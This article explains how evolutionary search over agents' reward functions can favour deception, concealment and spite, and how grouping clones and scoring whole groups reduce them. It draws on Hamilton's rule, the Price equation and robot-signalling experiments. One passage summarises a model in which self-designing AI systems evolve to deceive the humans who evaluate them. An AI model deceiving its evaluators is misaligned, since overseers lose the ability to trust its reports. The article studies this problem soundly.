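# Designing selection to reduce deception and spite in evolved agents

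## How evolution can give agents a drive to deceive or harm

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number as its reward, and learns to repeat the actions that brought more reward. In artificial systems, an engineer usually writes by hand the reward function, which determines which events bring reward. For animals, as *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) points out, theories of motivation leave the origin of this function to evolution. Evolutionary search imitates this process in software. A program generates many reward functions, lets agents learn from them, copies, with small random changes, those whose agents scored well, and discards the rest.

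When agents compete, an evolutionary search over their reward functions often favours those that lead agents to mislead or harm their rivals. The designer has some control over the outcome, because they decide how the search groups, scores and copies agents. Researchers disagree about how much control this gives, and in particular about whether it produces honest agents or only agents that hide their dishonesty well.

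### Two loops and one agent

In 2010 Satinder Singh and colleagues built a simulated forager that lives on a grid of squares, where food is hidden in boxes. An algorithm equivalent to evolution searched through possible reward functions for the agent. *Intrinsic motivations and open-ended learning* (2019) reports that the best ones rewarded it for opening boxes as well as for finding food.

In a simplified version of such a search, the genome consists of two numbers, the reward for eating and the reward for opening a box. A newborn agent has both numbers but no knowledge of the board. It wanders until it finds a box, opens it and receives the second number as reward. Its learning algorithm then makes the moves that led there a little more likely. After several thousand moves, the agent walks straight from box to box. This learning within one agent's lifetime is called the inner loop.

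When the life ends, the outer loop, an evolutionary search, copies, varies and discards agents across generations. It counts the food each agent ate, and that count is the agent's fitness, the score that determines how many copies of it enter the next generation. The copies inherit the two numbers, slightly altered, but none of the route that the parent learned, so every child has to learn the board from scratch.

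The search is for the reward function R that maximises E[F(R, M)], where M is a world drawn from some range of worlds, F is the fitness an agent reaches after learning from R in that world, and E is the average over the range. The survey *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023) presents this as a general framework and notes that a near-exhaustive search for good reward functions takes a great deal of time. For example, testing a single pair of numbers for the forager takes at least one whole lifetime of learning.

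An agent's fitness, drive and behaviour are distinct. Fitness is the food count, which the search program records and the agent never observes. The drive is the inherited reward function, which here gives reward for food and for open boxes. Behaviour is the route the agent learns. If every box on a board is empty, the agent keeps opening boxes because opening them still brings reward, but its fitness stays at zero. A search that counts only food can still produce a reward for opening boxes, because meals are rare early in life and an agent rewarded for opening boxes finds food sooner.

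When a designer subtracts points for a behaviour, the penalty changes which genomes the search copies, but no living agent feels it. Over many generations, the agents' drives shift towards whatever led agents to lose fewer points. Quite different drives may do this equally well. For example, an agent that finds false signals unpleasant and an agent that finds all signalling unpleasant will both send few false signals, and the search will not favour either one as long as they score the same. Which drives serve fitness can also change over time, because each agent's environment includes other agents. A drive that worked well against earlier rivals may work badly against their descendants.

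### Which drives the search can find

Selection can act only on drives that the genome can encode, and researchers have tried several encodings. *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* (2021) traces the idea of evolving rewards to David Ackley and Michael Littman, who in 1991 evolved agents that inherited their rewards. Later researchers used genetic programming to evolve small computer programs that generate rewards. Others evolved compact, human-readable formulas or the numerical settings of a hand-written reward.

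*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines an intrinsic reward as one computed only from what the agent observes during its lifetime, without hidden facts about the environment. An agent with such a reward can find truthfulness itself rewarding only if something it observes correlates with truthfulness.

*Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), by Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI systems that would learn roughly as the brain does, distinguishes an outer algorithm, which does the searching, from the inner algorithm that it edits. For the human brain, the outer algorithm is natural selection and the inner one is the brain's own algorithm. Byrnes thinks people are unlikely to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) by letting an automated search discover a learning algorithm and a reward calculation together as one black box.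 Automated search suits algorithms that are enormously complicated but take little compute to run, such as image classifiers, whereas learning algorithms take a lot of compute and rest on fairly simple principles. Byrnes therefore expects people to write the learning algorithm and reward function themselves and improve the reward function by trial and error. Byrnes finds it entirely plausible that an outer loop would tune a handful of legible settings within such a design, and the forager with its two numbers is a system of that kind.

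Byrnes returned to the matter in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), a reply to the reinforcement-learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton. As Byrnes reads their proposal, with some doubt about the details, a small learner inside the reward function would use people's verdicts of "good" and "bad" to set weights on perhaps a hundred measurable quantities, such as a company's profits or a user's body mass index. The weighted combination would be the main agent's reward. Byrnes objects that a sophisticated way of choosing among reward functions doesn't help if every one of them leads to dangerous behaviour.

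The objection depends on that "if", and Byrnes also thinks there is probably some reward function that would make an agent both highly capable and compassionate. The argument is therefore a problem only when the space of drives is badly chosen. That is still serious for evolved agents, because no improvement in scoring can produce an honest drive if the genome has no setting for one.

Humans are Byrnes's main evidence that better drives are possible. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, part of a series on brain-like AGI, traces our social instincts to genetically hardcoded circuitry in the hypothalamus and brainstem, using the example of the near-universal desire to feel liked or admired. One path proposed in *Two paths forward*, another part of the series (last revised in January 2026), is to reverse-engineer these innate drives, edit them and install them in machines. Compassion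 for friends and schadenfreude, the enjoyment of another's misfortune, seem to Byrnes to depend on separable circuits, so a builder might be able to strengthen one and weaken the other. Byrnes expects side effects, and allows that it may be impossible to separate other kind drives from unkind ones. An agent's goals also depend on its life experience, not only on its innate drives. Where many developers compete, Byrnes foresees pressure to replace generous agents of this type with selfish ones.

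Most reward functions in the technical literature depend only on outward actions and the state of the world. Byrnes calls these "behaviorist" and argues in *Reward Function Design* that human social drives differ because they also respond to what a person is thinking. For example, someone can feel sympathy merely from believing that a distant friend is suffering. If Byrnes is right, a search whose genomes can encode only rewards for visible events leaves out the type of drive that sometimes makes people kind when they gain nothing from it. However, Byrnes treats the neuroscience as a set of hypotheses, and says in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) that they need much more work and experimental data. According to *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, the problem of what code would give a machine good prosocial motives remains unsolved.

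### Deception, concealment, honesty and spite

We can extend the forager example by giving each agent a lamp and some neighbours. Agents that have found food tend to light their lamps, and their neighbours have learned to walk towards the light.

An agent signals honestly when its lamp matches what it has found, so that a neighbour who follows the light reaches food. Deception is behaviour that selection favours because it leads another agent to a false belief or a mistaken response. For example, an agent may light its lamp beside an empty box and eat elsewhere while its rivals converge on the light. An agent that flashes at random will also mislead a neighbour sometimes, but if the neighbour's error does not help the flashing persist, the agent is merely unreliable. Making the neighbours blind to the lamp tests for deception, because a deceptive signal then loses its advantage.

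Concealment is withholding or hiding information, including evidence of one's own deception. An agent that keeps its lamp dark over a full box is concealing the food. The line between concealment and deception is not sharp. If neighbours have come to read a dark lamp as a sign of an empty box, it misleads them as well as a false light would. Spite is behaviour that lowers the fitness of both the agent and its victim. A forager acts spitefully if it gives up its own feeding time to hold a box shut against a neighbour and gets nothing in return. Showing a false light is not spiteful, because the liar gets more food by doing it.

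An agent can deceive without intending to. A behaviour is functionally deceptive if its misleading effect helped it to spread or persist, and even a robot with 30 genes and a light can show this. For deception to be intended, the agent must represent what another agent believes and act to make that belief false. Misleading signals can do the same damage without that intent.

With two loops, evolution and lifetime learning, functional deception can arise in either one. A genome may make the sight of a rival walking the wrong way rewarding in itself, which gives the agent a drive to deceive. Or the genome may reward only eating, and the agent learns during its life that showing a false light leaves it more to eat. The two agents would be hard to tell apart by watching the board. In a setting where lying gained no food, however, the first agent would go on lying, while the second would gradually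 return to whatever fed it best. A designer who removed every inherited taste for deception would therefore still have to deal with agents that learn to lie to get food.

### When a trait spreads

The Price equation, which George Price published in the early 1970s, gives the change in the average of any trait from one generation to the next. Let z be the trait, for instance the tendency to send false signals, and let w be an agent's fitness divided by the population's average fitness. Then:

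change in average z = Cov(w, z) + E(w · Δz)

The covariance, Cov(w, z), measures how far agents with more of the trait also leave more copies. If liars leave more copies than other agents, this term is positive and lying spreads. In the second term, Δz is the difference between a parent's trait and the average trait of its offspring, and E is the average over parents, weighted by how many copies each leaves. This term covers changes during copying, mainly mutation.

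Suppose half of the agents lie. Liars leave 1.2 copies each on average and the others leave 0.8. The covariance is 0.1, so selection alone raises the share of liars from 50% to 60%. If copying also flips the trait in one in twenty offspring, in either direction, the second term is −0.01 and the share ends at 59%.

Kenneth Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives the equation and then replaces z with fitness. The first term becomes a variance, which is never negative, so without mutation average fitness can only rise or stay level. This is no longer guaranteed when mutation is appreciable.

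W. D. Hamilton's rule, from 1964, states when selection favours a behaviour that affects others. Suppose the behaviour costs the actor c units of fitness and gives a partner b units. Let g be an agent's tendency to act this way and p its partner's tendency. The agent's fitness is then a baseline − cg + bp, and its covariance with g is −c · Var(g) + b · Cov(p, g). Dividing by the variance Var(g), which is positive, leaves rb − c, where r stands for Cov(p, g)/Var(g). Selection therefore favours the behaviour when

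rb > c

Relatedness, r, measures how much more likely a partner is to share an agent's genes than a random member of the competing population. It is 1 between identical copies and 0 between agents paired at random. Since b and c can each be positive or negative, there are four kinds of behaviour.

| Behaviour | Effect on actor | Effect on recipient | When selection favours it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual benefit | gain (c < 0) | gain (b > 0) | always, if r is zero or more |
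| Selfishness | gain (c < 0) | loss (b < 0) | when the actor's gain exceeds r times the recipient's loss |
| Altruism | loss (c > 0) | gain (b > 0) | when r exceeds c/b |
| Spite | loss (c > 0) | loss (b < 0) | only if r is negative, and far enough below zero |

An honest light over a full box is altruism if the neighbours who arrive eat some of what the signaller would have had. If the signaller loses 2 units and a neighbour gains 6, selection favours the honest light when r is above one third. If a false light gains the liar 1 unit and the neighbour loses 4, selection favours the false light when r is below one quarter. So with the same board and the same food, identical copies should evolve the honest light and strangers the false one.

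### Why unrelated rivals mislead one another

When r = 0, the term rb is zero, so the recipient's loss doesn't affect the calculation, whether the neighbour loses 4 units or 400. Selection therefore favours any false signal that benefits its sender even slightly. It also favours keeping the lamp dark over a full box, since company would leave the sender worse off. Competition for places adds to the problem. If the search copies only the top 20 of 100 agents, a rival's lost meal can move the liar up the ranking even when the liar eats no more than before.

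The spread of such deception is self-limiting. A false light fools only neighbours who follow lights, and they keep following them only while lights lead to food more often than aimless walking does. As deceivers multiply, selection and learning both favour ignoring lights, so false lights become less useful. But a population that ignores signals also loses the benefit of honest ones. Where agents meet repeatedly and can tell one another apart, deception and its detection may instead grow more elaborate. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) describes how lasting relationships make reciprocity possible, and how reciprocity in turn rewards strategic cheating, detecting cheaters and evading detection.

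Harris models deception of the people who evaluate AI systems. The systems design their own successors, and the evaluators decide which lines receive computing power. If deceiving the evaluators increases an AI's fitness beyond what its real ability provides, evolution selects for both ability and deception. The convergence result behind this claim assumes that fitness has an upper bound and that every system has some minimum chance of producing a line of copies like itself. Harris suggests basing reproduction on purely objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, instead of human judgement.

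That remedy protects the evaluator from deception but does much less to protect the agents from each other. Harris's model doesn't cover this second case because it leaves out communication between AIs. The forager's food count is as objective as a score can be, and agents can't raise it by misleading the evaluator, but it still rewards any lie to another agent that gets the liar more food. To reduce deception among the agents, a designer has to change the circumstances in which lying raises the count.

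Natural selection offers some precedent. Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine* (2025), call it a ruthlessly competitive process in which altruism and cooperation evolve only under specific conditions. A designer can try to build such conditions into the outer loop, and has four levers for doing so:

- **Grouping.** The designer decides which genomes live side by side. Filling a group with close copies raises r, so that harm to a neighbour counts against the genome that caused it.
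- **Scoring.** The search can copy whole groups according to their joint success, and an agent that feeds itself by starving its companions then drags down the score on which its own copying depends.
- **Meeting.** Agents that can inspect, refuse or leave their partners may deprive a known liar of anyone to lie to.
- **Penalties.** The designer can subtract fitness for deception that somebody catches. On average this raises the cost c of a lie by the size of the penalty times q, the probability of detection.

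## Making group members copies of one another

A lie spreads when the liar's genome gains and another genome loses. In a clonal group, every member carries the same genome, so that genome bears both the gain and the loss. A lie that harms its victim more than it helps the liar therefore leaves the genome with fewer copies. If this argument holds, a designer can remove the motive to deceive without punishing or even detecting liars.

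### Why it does not pay to deceive a copy

Under Hamilton's rule, selection favours an honest light signal when rb > c, where r is relatedness, b is the total food the neighbours gain and c is the food the signaller loses to the crowd. Among strangers (r = 0), no benefit is large enough. At r = 0.25, b must be more than 4c, and among clones (r = 1) it only has to be more than c.

When group members are genetically identical (r = 1), selection can favour a signal only if it raises the group's total fitness. A false light that only diverts food from a neighbour to the signaller doesn't do that.

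The simplest form of Hamilton's rule assumes weak selection and genes whose effects add up, and evolved neural networks often satisfy neither assumption. Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) tested whether the rule still predicts how such networks evolve in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*. They simulated groups of eight small robots that pushed food items to a wall. Each robot had 33 genes, which determined how it drove and whether it kept the reward for an item or shared it among the other seven. They evolved 20 populations for 500 generations under each of 25 combinations of r and c/b, using five values of each. Sharing became common when r was greater than c/b and rare when r was smaller, and it drifted around its starting level of one half when the two were equal. The rule held even though a mutation's effect depended on a second gene in nearly 60%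 of the cases they examined.

Unrelated agents may actively avoid helping one another. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, robots that evolved alongside clones of themselves helped their partners at high rates, but robots with unrelated partners helped less often than chance would produce.

### Four ways of breeding signalling robots

In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) gave simulated robots a blue lamp they could signal with and observed how they evolved to use it. Groups of ten robots foraged in a square arena three metres across for ten one-minute trials. The arena contained a food source and a poison source, which both glowed red. A robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the paper underneath. Every twentieth of a second, a robot gained a point if it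 was at the food and lost a point if it was at the poison.

Lighting the lamp carried no direct penalty, but lighting it at the food could attract other robots. Only eight of the ten robots could feed at once, and they sometimes pushed one another away, so telling others about food put a robot at a disadvantage. Thirty genes set the connections of each robot's neural network, which controlled its two tracks and its lamp.

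Each population had 100 colonies of ten robots. The researchers independently varied the composition of the colonies and the level of selection. Under individual selection, the program chose the best 200 of the 1,000 robots as parents. Under colony selection, it chose all 200 robots from the best 20 colonies. It then recombined and mutated the parents' genomes. To make clonal colonies, it produced 100 new genomes and copied each one ten times. To make colonies of strangers, it produced 1,000 new genomes and distributed them at random. The researchers ran each of the four combinations 20 times, starting from random genomes and continuing for 500 generations.

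| Colony members | What the program selected | Signalling that evolved | Colony performance compared with robots whose lamps were disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | Whole colonies | Light near the food in 12 runs, near the poison in 8 | Higher |
| Clones | Individual robots | The same two systems, but with much weaker poison signals | Higher |
| Strangers | Whole colonies | The same two systems, again with weak poison signals | Higher |
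| Strangers | Individual robots | Light far from the food in all 20 runs | Lower |

The comparison with disabled lamps matters because the four breeding methods also produced foragers of different skill. Clonal colonies under colony selection foraged best even when no robot could signal, so ranking the four methods by performance alone would have overstated the benefit of communication. In her doctoral thesis, *The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies* (2009), Sara Mitri reports that the ability to signal raised performance by between 7% and 17% under three of the methods and lowered it by 4.7% under the fourth.

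In the clonal colonies under colony selection, robots approached blue light in all 12 runs where they used it to signal food, and avoided it in seven of the eight runs where they used it to signal poison. The food signallers scored about 260 points on average, and the poison signallers about 197. But no population switched systems in the last 200 generations, because changing only the signal or only the response would have broken communication. Clones can therefore remain stuck with a worse signalling system even when they share all their interests.

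Clones under individual selection provide the best evidence for the effect of grouping clones by itself, because the program selected robots without using their colonies' scores. Useful signalling still evolved, but these robots signalled only 18% of the time when they detected poison, compared with 82% for clones under colony selection. The weaker signalling was easier to abandon, and three populations switched from signalling poison to signalling food. Results were similar for unrelated robots under colony selection, which signalled poison 24% of the time and had one population switch. Grouping clones was therefore sufficient for honest signalling in this arena, but not necessary.

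Deceptive signalling evolved only in groups of unrelated robots under individual selection. These robots tended to light their lamps far from the food, yet in 17 of the 20 runs they still approached blue light. Floreano and colleagues suggest that robots at first flashed at random, and that blue light was brightest around the food because robots crowded there. Approaching blue light therefore helped robots find food, and selection then favoured those that lit up elsewhere, which reduced competition at the food. In the thesis, Mitri reinterprets this behaviour as concealment, because the robots were mainly suppressing light that would have revealed where the food was.

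### How reliability rises with relatedness

If relatedness makes signals honest, partial relatedness should make them partly honest. Mitri, Floreano and Keller tested this in *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots* (2011), using groups of eight robots in a similar arena where six could feed at once. They compared five levels of relatedness (0, 0.25, 0.54, 0.75 and 1) and evolved 30 populations at each level for 500 generations. At every level, the program selected individual robots, taking the best 160 of 800.

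To obtain intermediate levels, the researchers mixed clones of different genomes. Relatedness here is the probability that the robot receiving a signal is a clone of the robot sending it. Consider a group with three genomes in the proportions 3:3:2. Each of the six robots in the two trios has two clones among its seven companions, a probability of 2/7. Each robot in the pair has one clone, a probability of 1/7. The average over the group is

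r = (6 × 2/7 + 2 × 1/7) / 8 = 14/56 = 0.25

The same calculation gives 0.54 for a 6:1:1 split and 0.75 for a 7:1 split. The average is the right quantity only because these robots couldn't recognise their clones or aim signals at them. In a 7:1 group, the odd robot has no relatives, so if robots could detect that they were in this position, selection would favour misleading the other seven.

To measure reliability, the researchers examined what each robot saw before it reached the food. Whenever some blue light was visible, they ranked the four quarters of the robot's field of view from the brightest blue to the dimmest. They then calculated how often the food lay in the quarter of each rank, which gives four proportions, w₁ to w₄. The Shannon entropy of these proportions measures how uncertain the food's location remains:

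H = −(w₁ ln w₁ + w₂ ln w₂ + w₃ ln w₃ + w₄ ln w₄)

H is zero if the food always lies in the quarter with the same brightness rank, and about 1.39 if it lies in each quarter equally often. The reliability index, R = (1.39 − H)/1.39, therefore runs from 0 to 1. For example, if the food lies in the brightest quarter 70% of the time and in each of the others 10% of the time, H is 0.94 and R is 0.32.

The index R measures information, which is not quite the same as truthfulness. R would also be 1 if the food always lay in the dimmest quarter, since a robot could find it by driving away from the light. Counting this as information is sensible for populations that signal poison, but it means a high R alone doesn't prove that robots were leading one another to food. Data on where the robots used their lamps provide the missing evidence. As relatedness rose, they signalled more near the food (a correlation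 of 0.46) and less near the poison (−0.49) or elsewhere (−0.36).

Relatedness correlated with reliability (0.58) and performance (0.64), and reliability correlated with performance (0.84). To test whether signalling was responsible, Mitri and colleagues evolved further populations whose robots had lamps but couldn't see blue light. In these populations, relatedness did not correlate significantly with performance (0.12). Close relatives therefore foraged better because of their signals, not because cloning improved their driving. Unrelated robots that could see the light did worse than those that couldn't.

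Performance rose with relatedness up to 0.75, but groups at 0.75 and groups of pure clones did not differ significantly, so a designer might tolerate one stranger in eight for this task. The clones' signals were not especially precise either. Mitri's thesis, which describes an earlier set of 20 runs per level, reports a reliability of about 0.36 at r = 1, only slightly better than in the 70% example.

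The amount of signalling did not reliably indicate how honest it was. In the main experiment, total light emission did not correlate significantly with relatedness. Populations of strangers that signalled more performed worse, while populations of clones that signalled more performed much better. When the researchers slightly penalized each moment of light, reliability still rose with relatedness.

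Theory suggests that clones may sometimes need to signal very little. *Collective sensing and collective responses in quorum-sensing bacteria* describes a model by Brown and Johnstone in which bacteria use resources to produce both a chemical signal and the shared goods it triggers. In the model, clones produce a lot of the goods but keep the signal to what the paper calls a "conspiratorial whisper". As relatedness falls, signalling at first increases, because an individual can benefit by coercing its neighbours into contributing more.

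### Putting relatives into the reward

The robots in these experiments did not learn during their lives. Their genes set the connections of a network directly, so evolution shaped behaviour with no reward function in between. An agent that learns needs a drive under which treating its relatives well is rewarding. Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, wrote such a reward by hand. Their agents carry abstract genomes, and each agent receives its own payoff plus the payoffs of others, weighted by genetic similarity:

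inclusive reward of agent i = Pᵢ + Σ h(i, j) · Pⱼ, summed over every other agent j

Here P is an agent's individual payoff, and h is the Hamming similarity, the share of positions at which two genomes match. Agents with the genomes 1111 and 1110 match at three of four positions, so each adds three quarters of the other's payoff to its own.

The researchers tested the reward in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which a player who cooperates loses c and gives the partner b. With ordinary rewards, a player does better by defecting, whatever the partner does. With the inclusive reward, cooperating changes the player's reward by hb − c, which is a gain when hb > c. This condition has the form of Hamilton's rule, with h in place of r.

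The first experiment had 64 agents, one for every possible genome of six genes with two variants each. Every agent played all the others at each step. It could recognise each opponent and learn a separate response to it, but it could not see the opponent's genome or remember earlier moves. The agents learned to cooperate with opponents whose similarity to them was above c/b and to defect against the rest. Without the inclusive reward, they learned to defect against everyone. Cooperation need not divide the agents into separate teams, because an agent can cooperate with two others that defect against each other.

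The second experiment removed this recognition, so each agent had to treat all its partners alike. The researchers placed eight communities of eight identical agents on a network with an average of nine connections per agent. The inclusive reward again increased cooperation, which was more common when few connections ran between communities or when b was large compared with c. Some agents cooperated even without the inclusive reward.

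These results concern cooperation, not deception, because the games contain no signals that agents could use to lie. They also provide little evidence about whether an evolutionary search would discover the reward, because no agent in either experiment reproduced or died. Rosseau and colleagues plan to add births, deaths and mutation in Neural MMO, a simulated world in which agents gather food and water and can fight.

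An outer loop might even select against this reward, because h differs from r. Two random genomes made of two-variant genes match at half their positions on average. In the population of 64, a partner with h = 0.5 is therefore no more closely related than a random member, so r = 0, while h = 0.75 corresponds to r = 0.5. An agent with the inclusive reward would help even a partner with r = 0 whenever b was more than 2c. If agents competed for places in the next generation, those that helped such partners less would leave more copies. A designer who wanted the reward to survive selection would have to measure similarity relative to the population average or keep the reward outside the part of the genome that evolves.

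*Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) departs further from genetics. It defines relatedness by agents' tasks and goals, and measures costs and benefits in productivity. An engineer can then make any two machines "relatives" by choosing their goals. This may be useful in a fixed team, but it gives no protection against selection, because helping a machine with the same goal doesn't by itself produce more copies of the helper's genome.

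### A shared interest is not a drive for honesty

Clonal grouping removes a conflict of interest, but it doesn't necessarily give the agents a drive to be honest. For example, the foragers with lamps could have any of three genomes. The first makes showing a true light rewarding. The second makes the sight of a neighbour eating rewarding. The third rewards only the agent's own meals, but connects the lamp directly to the food sensor, so the agent cannot choose when to light it. In clonal groups, all three may produce the same lights and score equally well.

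The differences appear when circumstances change. If a false light would lead neighbours to more food than a true one, an agent with the second genome would learn to show it. An agent with the third genome would start to lie if it gained control of its lamp and lying left it more to eat. Selection in clonal groups also never acts on how an agent treats outsiders, so that behaviour depends on chance or on whatever the drive implies.

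Clonal selection can even favour deception. In the arena of Floreano and colleagues, the food had room for only eight of the ten robots. Suppose the last two to arrive could not feed and only pushed the others away. A light that misled these two into going to an empty corner would not reduce their fitness and would raise the colony's total, so selection at r = 1 would favour it. Floreano and colleagues did not report such a signal among their clones, but Hamilton's rule allows one, because it adds up gains and losses of fitness regardless of whether a signal is true.

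Learning agents pose a further problem, because two clones inherit the same reward function but each learns from its own rewards. If the genome rewards only the agent's own eating, the clones may learn to deceive each other throughout their lives, which lowers the fitness of their shared genome. The outer loop will then favour other genomes, if the space of possible drives contains something better. The search would need to be able to express rewards such as the one Rosseau and colleagues wrote.

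### Cheats that arise by mutation

In the signalling experiments, the program kept the ten members of each clonal colony identical by mutating each genome before copying it. A mutation for keeping the lamp dark therefore appeared in all ten at once, leaving no honest companion to exploit. However, the program tested only 100 new genomes per generation this way, compared with 1,000 in colonies of strangers.

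Such mutants never disappear entirely. Suppose that honest clones leave 20 copies for every 16 left by clones that keep their lamps dark, a 20% disadvantage for the cheats. If one honest genome in 100 mutates into a cheat in each generation, selection removes cheats as fast as mutation adds them when they make up about 0.01/0.2, or 5%, of colonies. In Waibel and colleagues' experiments with food-sharing robots, a little selfishness likewise remained even where r was greater than c/b, and it was rarer where selection against it was stronger.

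If the program copies first and mutates each copy separately, cheats can appear in otherwise honest groups. At the same rate of one in 100, about 10% of groups of ten would contain at least one. A cheat can eat more than its neighbours and be selected as a parent. But if the program then fills a new group with its copies, they can exploit only one another, and they lose the advantage within a generation.

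Van Dyken, Linksvayer and Wade (2011), in *Kin Selection*, worked out the general theory. When costs and benefits add up linearly and Hamilton's rule holds, selection never rids a population of cheats, because mutation keeps producing them, but each line of cheats dies out without taking over. The cheats present at any time cause a loss of fitness, the "cheater load", which can favour policing. In this model, raising relatedness reduces the load more efficiently than policing does.

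In *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters*, Bastiaans, Debets and Aanen (2016) studied what can happen when genomes are no longer kept separate, using the fungus *Neurospora crassa*. Its threads can fuse with those of neighbouring colonies, so that nuclei from different spores mix in one body. The researchers grew eight lines that could fuse and eight with a mutation that prevented fusion, which kept each colony clonal.

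After 31 transfers to fresh medium, spore yield had fallen in every line that could fuse, to about a third of the original on average. It had not changed significantly in the clonal lines. All the fusing lines came from a single strain and were nearly uniform at the start, but this did not prevent cheats from arising later by mutation. The cheats invested less in the shared body and took resources from nuclei that invested more. When the researchers paired three evolved types with a strain that those types couldn't fuse with, the cheats no longer had a significant advantage, which indicates that their advantage had come from fusion.

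Cheats did not always take over, though. After ten further transfers, seven of the eight fusing lines still contained both cheats and cooperative types. In one of them, a cheat had an advantage only while it was rare. Separation did not fully protect the clonal lines either, as Bastiaans and colleagues found some low-yielding types there too.

In quorum sensing, bacteria release a chemical signal and produce shared goods when enough of it accumulates. *Kin selection, quorum sensing and virulence in pathogenic bacteria* reports that the normal strain took over completely when it and a cheating mutant infected separate mice. In mixed infections the mutant increased, because it could use the goods without making them. *Microbial Primer* reports the same dependence on relatedness in a second species, *Staphylococcus aureus*. These mutants freeloaded rather than sending false signals, so the bacteria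 support the argument about cheating in general more directly than the argument about lies.

### When neighbours are also rivals

Placing offspring near their parents tends to make neighbours relatives, without the designer having to assemble clonal groups. But relatives who stay close together also compete for the same places. Taylor (1992), in *Altruism in viscous populations*, showed that in a simple population this competition exactly cancels the benefit of relatedness.

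Taylor's model divides the population into patches with N breeding females each. An altruistic act reduces the actor's offspring by c and increases the total offspring of the females on her patch, herself included, by b. After breeding, the mothers die. Each daughter stays on the patch with probability s and otherwise moves to a distant one. The daughters on each patch then compete for its N places.

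Let R be a female's relatedness to a random offspring born on her patch, and suppose that reproduction is asexual. The act loses her c offspring with relatedness 1 and creates b offspring with average relatedness R. It also adds b − c offspring to the patch in total. A fraction s of these stay and displace other competitors, and a displaced competitor was itself born on the patch with probability s. The full effect on the actor's genes is

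W = −c + bR − s²(b − c)R

R depends on the size of the patch and on how many daughters stay. Two offspring have the same mother with probability 1/N. Otherwise they are related by R, provided that both mothers were born on the patch:

R = 1/N + ((N − 1)/N) · s²R

When Taylor combined the two equations, s dropped out. The condition W > 0 became b/N > c, so the act spreads only if the actor's own share of the benefit exceeds her cost.

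In patches of four females whose daughters stay with probability 0.9, R is about 0.64, but altruism spreads only if b is more than 4c. At that point, the altruistic female's own quarter of the benefit exceeds c. If competition among relatives had no effect, b would only have to be more than about 1.6c. Making the daughters stay more often raises R, but it also raises competition by just enough to cancel the gain.

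According to *Genetic relatedness in viscous populations* (1994), Hamilton's rule still gives the right condition here if one measures relatedness, r, against the local competitors. On Taylor's patches, a female is no more closely related to her neighbours than to the rivals their offspring displace, so her relatedness to her neighbours is effectively zero. A designer who counts matching genes but ignores who competes with whom can therefore greatly overestimate r.

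The problem bears on two simulations from the 1990s that Mitri describes, one by Ackley and Littman and one by Oliphant. In both, the program placed offspring near their parents on a grid, and stable communication evolved. The researchers attributed this to kinship. Ezequiel Di Paolo objected in 1999 that other properties of the grid might have been responsible, because neither study had varied relatedness systematically. Rosseau and colleagues' network experiment avoids Taylor's cancellation only because its agents never compete to reproduce.

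The signalling robots escaped the cancellation for a different reason. Their program chose parents from the whole population and then built new groups, so a clonal colony that found more food took places from other colonies rather than from its own members. Taylor found that altruism can also spread if offspring help one another just before they disperse, because many of those who benefit then compete elsewhere. A software designer can arrange this by letting close copies live together and then making their offspring compete with the whole population.

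## Scoring whole groups instead of individuals

Clonal groups make a search less varied, because ten agents in a group test only one genome. A designer who wants to mix genomes can instead score whole groups, adding up the food each group eats and copying every member of the groups with the highest totals. As among clones, a false light that only moves a meal from one member to another then gains nothing. *Role Differentiation in a Coupled Resource Ecology under Multi-Level Selection* (2026) describes a simulation of flocking agents that can take resources from one another. The group's score leaves out these transfers because they cancel.

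This approach is attractive because the designer needs to know so little. Group members don't have to be relatives, and nobody has to detect a lie or identify the liar. When b > c, selection also favors honesty that hurts the honest agent, as it does among clones.

### How honesty can lose in every group and still spread

The Price equation can separate competition inside groups from competition between them. Suppose that all groups are the same size and that copying is exact, so the change in a trait's average is simply Cov(w, z) across all agents. Write each agent's fitness as its group's average, W, plus the agent's own deviation from that average, and split its trait in the same way, with Z as the group's average. When we multiply the two deviations out and average over the population, the cross terms vanish, because the deviations inside any group add up to zero. This leaves

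change in average z = Cov(W, Z) + E[Cov(w, z) within each group]

The between-group term, Cov(W, Z), is positive if groups with more of the trait leave more copies. The within-group term is negative if agents with more of the trait do worse than their groupmates. *The Price equation program* (2018) derives the same split by treating each group as a parent. Selection within the group then appears as a copying error, because an honest group leaves descendants that are less honest than it was.

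For example, suppose one group of ten has eight honest agents and another has two. Every agent has a baseline fitness of 10. Each honest agent loses 1 unit of fitness and provides 5 units, split evenly among its nine groupmates. In the first group, an honest agent ends up with 10 − 1 + 7 × 5/9 = 12.89, and a dishonest one with 10 + 8 × 5/9 = 14.44.

| | Group with 8 honest agents | Group with 2 honest agents |
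|---|---|---|
| Fitness of each honest agent | 12.89 | 9.56 |
| Fitness of each dishonest agent | 14.44 | 11.11 |
| Total fitness of the group | 132 | 108 |
| Share of honest agents before selection | 80% | 20% |
| Share of honest agents after selection | 78.1% | 17.7% |

The share of honest agents falls within both groups. But honest agents produce 122.2 of the 240 copies, so their overall share rises from 50% to 50.9%. The between-group term is +0.030 and the within-group term is −0.021. If each group had five honest agents instead, the groups would be equally successful, the between-group term would be zero, and the overall share of honest agents would fall to 46.8%.

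The result looks like Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds in every subgroup reverses in the pooled data because of a confounding variable. Gardner (2015), in *The genetical theory of multilevel selection*, considers this a poor analogy. Groups of altruists do better because they contain altruists, so there is no confounder.

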